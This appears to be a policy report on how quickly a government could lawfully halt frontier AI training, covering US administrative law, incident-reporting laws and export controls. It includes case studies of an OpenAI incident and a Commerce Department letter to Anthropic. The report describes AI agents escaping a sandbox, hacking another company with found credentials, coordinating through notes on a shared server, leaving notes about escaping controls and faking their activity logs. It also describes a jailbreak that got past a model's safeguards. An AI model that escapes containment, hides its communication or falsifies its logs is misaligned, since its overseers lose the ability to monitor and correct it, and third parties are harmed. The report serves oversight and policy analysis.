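# How quickly a government could legally halt frontier AI training

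## What a legal halt to AI training involves, and how its speed is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. Much of the work is training, a computing run that lasts weeks or months and produces a model or develops it further. A government that thought a run was dangerous might want to stop it before it finished. How quickly it could lawfully do so, and whether its order would hold up in court, is mostly untested. No US statute appears to give any agency express power over training, so the evidence comes largely from orders against AI models already in use and from other industries, such as aviation and offshore drilling.

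### What stops when training stops

A model consists of a vast set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Training changes the weights in small steps. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the software adjusts the weights to make the predictions more accurate. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or looking up a fact, and the software scores the attempts and adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. The model therefore runs code and uses tools while it is still being trained, sometimes with a path to the internet. For that reason, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ranks frontier reinforcement learning among the company's highest-risk work.

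To stop a run, engineers end the jobs on the chips. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, mainly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails, and those copies stay in storage after the chips go idle. The company can load the latest copy at any time and resume training from almost the same point. It can also use the copy as it is, since a partly trained model still runs. An order that required only an end to the computation would therefore amount to a pause. Officials who wanted more than a pause would have to add other terms, such as a ban on restarting without permission or on running the saved copies.

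Governments might even demand that companies delete models. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes settlements in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data. These settlements are only a partial precedent for an emergency order, because the companies agreed to the deletion to settle a case.

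OpenAI voluntarily stopped frontier training twice in 2026, and the details are useful to anyone drafting a legal order. The first pause followed an incident in July, when the company's models got out of a test environment and hacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It then cleared its research jobs one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed changes first. OpenAI reported that its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller runs were going ahead.

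The second pause came in September. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, and training restarted on October 1. However, OpenAI abandoned the run in which the trouble had occurred and planned a new one with more safety measures, as the Chinese business daily 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Because a developer can resume some training runs and not others, a halt order would have to specify which jobs it covered. A vague order would leave that choice to the developer.

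Halting training does not affect the models the public already uses. Work on customer-facing products continued during the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and ChatGPT ran as normal in September. Likewise, a company that has to withdraw a model from use is still free to train the next one. Customers notice a withdrawal at once, and some may have grounds to sue. A training halt happens in data centres that outsiders can't see into, so it is less disruptive for the public and harder for officials to check.

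The nearest thing to an American precedent came in June 2026, when the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models through an export-control letter and asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. It applied only to releasing models, and neither company had to stop a training run.

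### Five steps from danger to halt

This report measures the speed of a legal halt as the time from the danger signal to the developer's compliance with a binding stop. The danger signal is the first observable event or test result suggesting that a model or training run could cause serious harm. A binding stop is an order that the developer must obey at once, with penalties for refusal. A request like the one to OpenAI in June doesn't qualify, even if the company complies. There are five steps between the danger signal and compliance.

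1. Officials learn of the danger. The developer will usually see the signal first, and may be the only one to see it.
2. Officials decide to act. Somebody with the authority has to conclude that the evidence justifies a stop.
3. Lawyers prepare the legal instrument. For a court order, this step includes the wait for a judge; for a regulation, any period of public comment; for a new statute, the whole passage through Congress.
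4. The government serves the instrument, that is, formally delivers it to the company.
5. The developer complies.

Compliance can be very quick. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers jobs in which a model generates output, including its attempts during reinforcement learning. Pretraining doesn't depend on such output, so the 35 seconds may not apply to it, though ending a pretraining job shouldn't take long either. The figure also applies to a developer that wants to stop, whereas a company under an unwelcome order might first spend a day asking its lawyers what the order covers. Officials would still need some way to confirm that the chips had gone idle. Even so, these hours or days are short compared with the time the earlier steps can take.

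### Orders to one company and rules for everyone

The time needed for the legal work depends a good deal on whether the government targets one company or a whole industry. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review agency actions, treats the two differently. A rule usually applies to everyone in a category, such as all developers whose training runs exceed a certain size, while an order sets requirements for named parties.

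To issue a rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comment, respond to the significant points, and wait 30 days before the rule takes effect. The Administrative Procedure Act's good-cause exception lets an agency skip notice and comment when delay would be impracticable or harmful. An order, which is a command to named parties, is usually delayed by a hearing. Some statutes avoid this delay by allowing an immediately effective order, which binds the parties as soon as it is issued, with any hearing held afterwards.

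Export controls on chips provide an example of each kind. On August 26, 2022, the Commerce Department sent the chipmaker Nvidia an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. The letter covered certain chips going to China and Russia and took effect immediately. That October, the department issued a general rule on AI chips. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall outside the rule and kept selling to China. On October 17, 2023, the department announced a new rule to cover the redesigned chips. It waived the 30-day wait, and the rule took effect a few days later, as Bullock and colleagues describe.

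The 2023 rule took a few days from its announcement, almost as fast as the letter, but it came a year after the rule that Nvidia designed around. A training run may last only weeks, so the time that matters is measured from when the problem became visible, and by that measure the 2023 rule was far slower.

Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. Frontier developers employ many foreign nationals, so a control of this kind could restrict which technology a company can share with its own employees.

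### How an order can fail in court

If a judge suspends a stop order the next morning, the halt lasts only a day. The developer is the obvious challenger, since the order injures it directly. A court might also hear challenges from others with a concrete injury of their own, such as a cloud provider that loses the developer's business, though the order affects them less directly.

A challenger would first ask for a stay, which suspends a government order or a lower court's ruling while a challenge is heard. It might instead seek a temporary restraining order (TRO), which briefly freezes the situation until a judge can hold a fuller hearing. After that hearing, the judge can grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case is decided. Either side can use these tools, so the government could seek a TRO to stop a training run, and the developer could seek one to stop the government.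 In an urgent case, a judge can rule on a TRO within a day or so, while a preliminary injunction more often takes weeks. For both, the judge weighs the challenger's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer while the case continues. A developer would point to idle chips and a shrinking lead over its competitors. The government would point to an irreversible danger and would have to show evidence for it.

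Several of the usual grounds for striking down an order apply most strongly to orders that officials write in a hurry. A court can set aside a rule because the agency skipped public comment without good cause. It can also find the agency's reasoning inadequate, for example because the agency never connected its evidence to the measure it chose. An agency that acts within a day of a danger signal won't have much of a written record to defend. Constitutional due process also requires that the company get notice and a fair chance to respond, if not before the order then soon after it.

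Free speech is a less obvious ground for challenging a halt, but it succeeded in the 1990s, when courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software as prior restraints, meaning bans on speech before it takes place. Scholars still disagree about when computer code counts as protected expression. Bullock and colleagues suggest that there may be a stronger case for restricting model weights than other code, because weights instruct a machine and humans can't read them. They add that controls on unpublished commercial software seldom raise a viable free-speech objection. Training a model inside a company's data centre doesn't publish anything, so the objection is probably weaker against a halt to training than against a ban on releasing a finished model.

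Some of this law has already come up in a dispute between Anthropic and the government. Security Boulevard's *AI governance by terms of service is not governance at all* (2026) notes that a court intervened on administrative-law grounds when Anthropic tried to keep limits on what the government could do with its models. The article describes the ruling as a reminder that officials need statutory authority and that judges can check whether they have it.

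### What existing law covers

The most basic objection to a halt order is that Congress never authorised it. In 2024, Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI asked whether the US government could use existing law to track and license AI hardware, the creation of frontier models and their release. Their short answer was "no". A complete regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

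They considered more than a single emergency stop. Ordering one company to pause for two weeks requires much less statutory authority than a permanent licensing system does, and a court might allow the first while rejecting the second. They also deliberately included powers that the government was unlikely to use or that would face serious legal challenge, but still found nothing that Congress had written with AI training in mind. They found only powers that officials might stretch. Export controls could in theory require licences for activities related to creating a model, though the government had used them mainly against hardware. The Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict certain dealings involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency, might provide some of the necessary authority. Federal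 contracts could forbid a developer to build frontier models without agreed precautions, but a company could avoid most of these conditions by turning down the money.

The FTC can act on likely harm before it happens. Its power covers "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and Bullock and colleagues thought it might police careless AI development case by case, as a stopgap. But the commission had shown little interest in that role, and its experience is in consumer protection, not weapons or cyberattacks.

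A US agency or president that extends an old power to AI training risks losing in court under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. A developer would argue that stopping a frontier training run is such a decision, and the government would answer that it had acted against only one run at one company. It is hard to predict which description a court would accept. Bullock and colleagues declined to estimate any power's chances in litigation because so much would depend on the details of its use.

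No federal statute since July 2024 appears to have changed the legal position. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but according to ARI no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. An official would therefore have little to enforce against a company whose own safety plan permitted the training run. ARI's list of what a federal law must contain includes a procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a model's deployment, but that item doesn't mention training. After the government's intervention against Anthropic in June, NPR's *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* (2026) reported confusion over whether the administration had the legal authority to suspend AI technology.

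Bills before Congress include one that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*) and one that would require a government permit for advanced development (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). In late September, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only a weak measure on electricity costs before the November elections. Members of the incoming Congress want to go further, but their bills would have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation, as Londono (2026) pointed out in mid-November in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

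## How long before officials know: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No government ordered OpenAI to stop anything. But OpenAI later published a timeline of the incident, much of it accurate to the minute, which lets us measure how long it took before officials could learn of the danger.

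OpenAI was testing two models as agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, but they could fetch software packages through an internal server called Artifactory, and flaws in that server let them escape. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with safeguards. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

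### From breakout to announcement

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents reached the public internet at 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC). They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and on July 10 they found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. A Hugging Face server first returned internal data to them at 04:38 on July 11, and by that afternoon an agent was running its own commands there. The intrusion continued until July 13. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part.

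Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week" without naming the day, so Hugging Face took between two and five days to notice. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. At that point the police had a report of a crime by an unknown attacker, so nobody could have addressed a stop order to OpenAI.

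OpenAI did not yet know of its connection to the breach when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about odd activity inside the company's network, and staff began stopping the agents' test runs at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

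OpenAI told the public on July 21. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) was published at 3:45 pm Eastern (19:45 UTC), so the announcement came no later than that, almost 14 days after the agents first accessed the internet. The alert came eleven and a half days after that first access, and investigation and disclosure took the remaining two days or so.

There is no clear public date for when OpenAI told officials. The technical report's account of the company's response mentions Hugging Face, outside lawyers and security consultants, but no government agency. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported on July 23 that the White House was following the incident. OpenAI may have contacted officials in Washington earlier. If it did not, they could have read the news when it became public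 on July 21, and the calculations below use that date.

Officials then had to gather evidence. On August 4, two weeks after the announcement, Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. The incident also prompted a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act.

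### Warnings in May and June

Counting from July 8 understates the delay, because OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before then. On May 8, an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete without the internet, and it tried to break through Artifactory to get online. Four days later, in another training run, an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By May 26, agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the time it happened.

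A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this decision from the technical report. On July 5, after the server crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and let cyber evaluations resume on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

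Any of these dates could reasonably count as the danger signal. The case for May 26 is fairly strong, since the models had got around a restriction and staff had seen it. The public found out eight weeks after that date and 24 days after the June 27 alert. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It's harder to say how much its managers knew. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour, but only for June 26 to July 13, and Mission Local reported that they had agreed not to examine how well the company responded.

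The May events also matter because they happened during training, and the research agents that set up a new message board on July 8 had been trained while the old one was running. A halt in late May might have interrupted the training of the model that later led the attack, but no official was in a position to order one.

### What developers must report, and when

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the main American reporting law in force. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovery. An earlier bill analysis by the California State Assembly described the 15 days as running from the incident itself, which would have been much stricter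 here because discovery took so long.

The definition of an incident is narrow. In the statute's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there are four kinds:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
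- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce that behaviour

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the law's deception provision could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena went through the provision's elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) and thought the incident arguably fell outside the law. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every means available. The evaluation was designed to bring out hacking skills, though presumably not an attack on a real company. The requirement of higher catastrophic risk looked hardest to meet because the damage was limited.

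California's officials agreed that no report was due. At a hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the emergency office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR's findings, published later that month, included evidence that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case for deception but leaves open the question about catastrophic risk. The emergency office continued to defend the law's narrow scope. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, and that those didn't trigger the law either.

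SB 53 covers models that a company has not released. A report must state whether the incident involved internal use, and the definition does not require that the public have access to the model. The law's coverage of models still in training is less certain. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that includes later reinforcement learning. An incident during reinforcement learning would usually count, because pretraining would already have taken a very large model past the threshold. If an incident happened early in pretraining, the developer could argue that there was no frontier model yet.

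In August, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had crossed a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and it paused some internal work on the model, Fortune reported. A test result like this is a danger signal, but it isn't one of California's four kinds of incident. The state would normally learn of it from the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers submit every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and a training run could be over by then.

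New York's RAISE Act cuts the deadline to 72 hours, but it wasn't in force in July. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports under the act, like those in California, must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. However, Arnold and Llerena found that New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the shorter deadline doesn't help with an event like the Hugging Face hack if the definition doesn't cover it.

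The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline seems to fit the Hugging Face hack best, but the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. That exemption fits the unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The EU couldn't enforce these duties until August.

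A report might also go to an office with little power to act on it. California may forward reports to the federal government but doesn't have to, and Arnold and Llerena point out that European officials can share theirs with the United States only under a confidentiality agreement. A state attorney general might ask a court for an injunction to enforce a reporting law, but would first have to learn that the developer had broken it.

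Arnold and Llerena want wider reporting duties that cover unexpected events and security failures before anybody is hurt. They don't want every deadline to be short, because writing reports takes staff away from containing the problem, so they suggest a brief notice first and the details later. The brief notice is the important part for a government that might need to stop a training run, because officials could start preparing an order as soon as they received it.

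### How fast OpenAI stopped

A government order to halt training would take at least as long to work as a willing developer takes to stop. In July, OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert to stop the first test runs. It had nothing as fast as the 35-second halt system it described in November. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. OpenAI stopped all training related to the model on July 25, six days after the alert. On July 29, it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

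A company under a court order on July 25 could have been in breach for four days without knowing it. The new system should make that less likely, but somebody still has to identify the right jobs and decide to stop them. In June, staff saw an alert and chose to carry on, and a 35-second switch wouldn't have changed that. OpenAI's later pause, from September 20 to October 1, shows that it can keep frontier training stopped for 11 days when it wants to, but gives little indication of how soon a halt can begin.

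### Adding up the delays

Suppose officials had wanted to stop OpenAI's training, and each of the four steps after they learned of the danger, from the decision to compliance, had taken one day. Four days would be very fast for most governments. The table starts on July 8 and includes the 12 days until July 20, when OpenAI connected the attack with its own models. It treats each reporting rule as if it had applied and the developer had used all the time allowed.

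| Route to officials | Days until OpenAI knew | Days until officials knew | Assumed legal steps | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement, as happened | 12 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| California, 24 hours | 12 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| New York, 72 hours | 12 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| EU code, 5 days | 12 | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| California, 15 days | 12 | 15 | 4 | 31 |

Under California's ordinary deadline, officials would not have known about the incident for 27 of the 31 days. They would have received the report on August 4, ten days after OpenAI stopped the training on its own. Even an order prepared and obeyed instantly would have saved only four days.

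Better monitoring would save more time. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alert would have come by early on July 10, at least nine days sooner than the actual one. It would have saved time only if staff had treated it as a reason to stop, which they didn't do in June. If the count starts on May 26 instead, the public announcement came after 56 days, and the same four legal steps would bring the total to 60 days, by which time some training runs would have finished.

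## The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Four days would be fast for most governments to complete the legal steps, but in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face hack, the US government needed only about one. On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By about 10 pm that day, the company had switched both off for every customer. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The letter did not stop any training, but it shows how quickly officials can act against a frontier developer when they want to.

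### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like help with a cyberattack. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming and officials had not objected.

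Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces how the news reached the government. Amazon notified Anthropic promptly. Then, on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

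The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to take the model down voluntarily. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Anthropic kept the models up. Lutnick, acting on President Trump's instructions, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a letter was on its way.

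The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from using the models without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A US official recounted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Amodei rang Lutnick that night after realising the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

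| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Release to Amazon's warning | 2 days |
| Warning to letter | About 1 day |
| Letter to shutdown | Under 5 hours |
| Shutdown to partial release of Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| Shutdown to end of all controls | 18 days |

The one-day figure probably makes the government look a little faster than it is. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, so some of the internal argument had already taken place. Officials also heard about the problem quickly because the model was on sale and other companies were testing it, whereas a model still in training has no customers who could alert the Treasury.

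### Two accounts of the danger

The government has not published its evidence. Its fullest public account came from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted by the law professor Rozenshtein in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). In the letter, Lutnick raised a more specific concern, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026), but he included no supporting facts. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish the basis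 for this suspicion. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it.

Anthropic's account is much less alarming. The company said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

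More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask.

Anthropic's evidence is the more specific, and outsiders can reproduce much of it on public models. But the company had an obvious interest in the result, and the tests don't show how much further a determined attacker might have got with other prompts. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of Fable 5's hacking abilities, but Anthropic thought somebody probably would eventually. Officials had about a day to decide how much weight to give that possibility. With a dangerous training run, they might have no more time and less evidence, since they couldn't try the model without the developer's help.

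### How the controls came off

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. The US official who spoke to Axios said the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, decided that Anthropic's changes were not good enough and asked for more. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

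On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that these partners were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained blocked until Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and the public could use it again the next day.

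According to DW, Anthropic promised in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The government thus used an export control on two models to obtain promises about future ones, although it had no obvious legal power to demand those promises directly.

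### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls US exports of civilian technology with possible military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter normally checks a published list to see whether a product needs a licence for a given destination. BIS has to write a rule to change that list, but it can impose a licence requirement without writing a rule by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter.

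The regulations let officials give the notice orally if they follow it in writing within two working days. In principle, a phone call could therefore have bound Anthropic several hours before the letter did. A person who deliberately exports without a required licence can face up to 20 years in prison, and Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS had fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. The 2022 letter to Nvidia was one of them. But the earlier letters usually concerned particular customers or countries, whereas Lutnick required a licence for every destination and every "foreign person". The regulations define that term to include companies incorporated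 abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Under the deemed-export rule, the licence requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a person that a licence is required. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

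The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks. If the government began that assessment after hearing from Amazon, it had less than a day and a half to finish.

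It is less clear whether section 4817 allows such speed. The section covers technologies that agencies have identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what authority it had to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). If the department had to finish the process first, it could not have acted in a day, and probably not in a month.

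### What a court could still review

An order written in an afternoon would normally be easy to challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but the Export Control Reform Act removes most of this risk. 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts officials' actions under the export control law from the APA's requirements for rulemaking and hearings, and from its provisions on judicial review. BIS therefore doesn't have to show good cause for acting without public comment, and a company can't use the APA to argue that the bureau's reasoning was inadequate.

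A company can still go to court to claim that the order violates the Constitution or that officials acted outside the powers Congress gave them. The second kind of claim, called *ultra vires*, rarely succeeds. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the Commerce Department's decision to put a Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, on an export blacklist. Under the test the court applied, a challenger must show that officials plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, not just that they probably misread it.

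Anthropic might have had a better chance with a constitutional claim. It could have argued that the letter restricted protected speech, or punished the company for its dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which, if true, would be a legitimate reason to treat Anthropic differently.

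### Is using a model an export?

The biggest statutory question is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner prompts its model and gets an answer. The user never receives the model's weights or source code, and the computation may happen entirely in the United States.

BIS's own past positions favour the challengers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided the user didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) discussed the letter. Congress also seems to have thought that the bureau lacked this power. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls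 to remote access and would hardly be needed if those controls already applied.

The wording of the regulations is another problem for the government. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a comparison with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, and that exemption might have covered Fable 5.

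The government has two possible replies. The first relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access looks more like transferring the technology. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this. But distillation is laborious and produces only an imitation, as does reconstructing source code from object code, so the comparison with object code is a fairly good answer to this argument.

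The other reply is that a model's answers could themselves count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that helped somebody build a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and the user certainly receives it.

Rozenshtein thinks this argument could arguably apply to some of a model's outputs. But in his letter, Lutnick controlled the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled item that their outputs would help build.

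The choice of 744.22 was also odd. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use them. But that fear concerns a handful of countries, and it doesn't easily explain why a Canadian programmer needed a licence. Charlie Bullock, first author of the 2024 review of existing powers, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The challengers seem to have had the stronger case on remote access, but it is much harder to say whether it was strong enough to meet the *ultra vires* test.

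### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. It filed suit in federal court in Washington, DC, on June 23, and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the judge to set the letter aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime. Its complaint claimed that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which a separate sanctions law protects.

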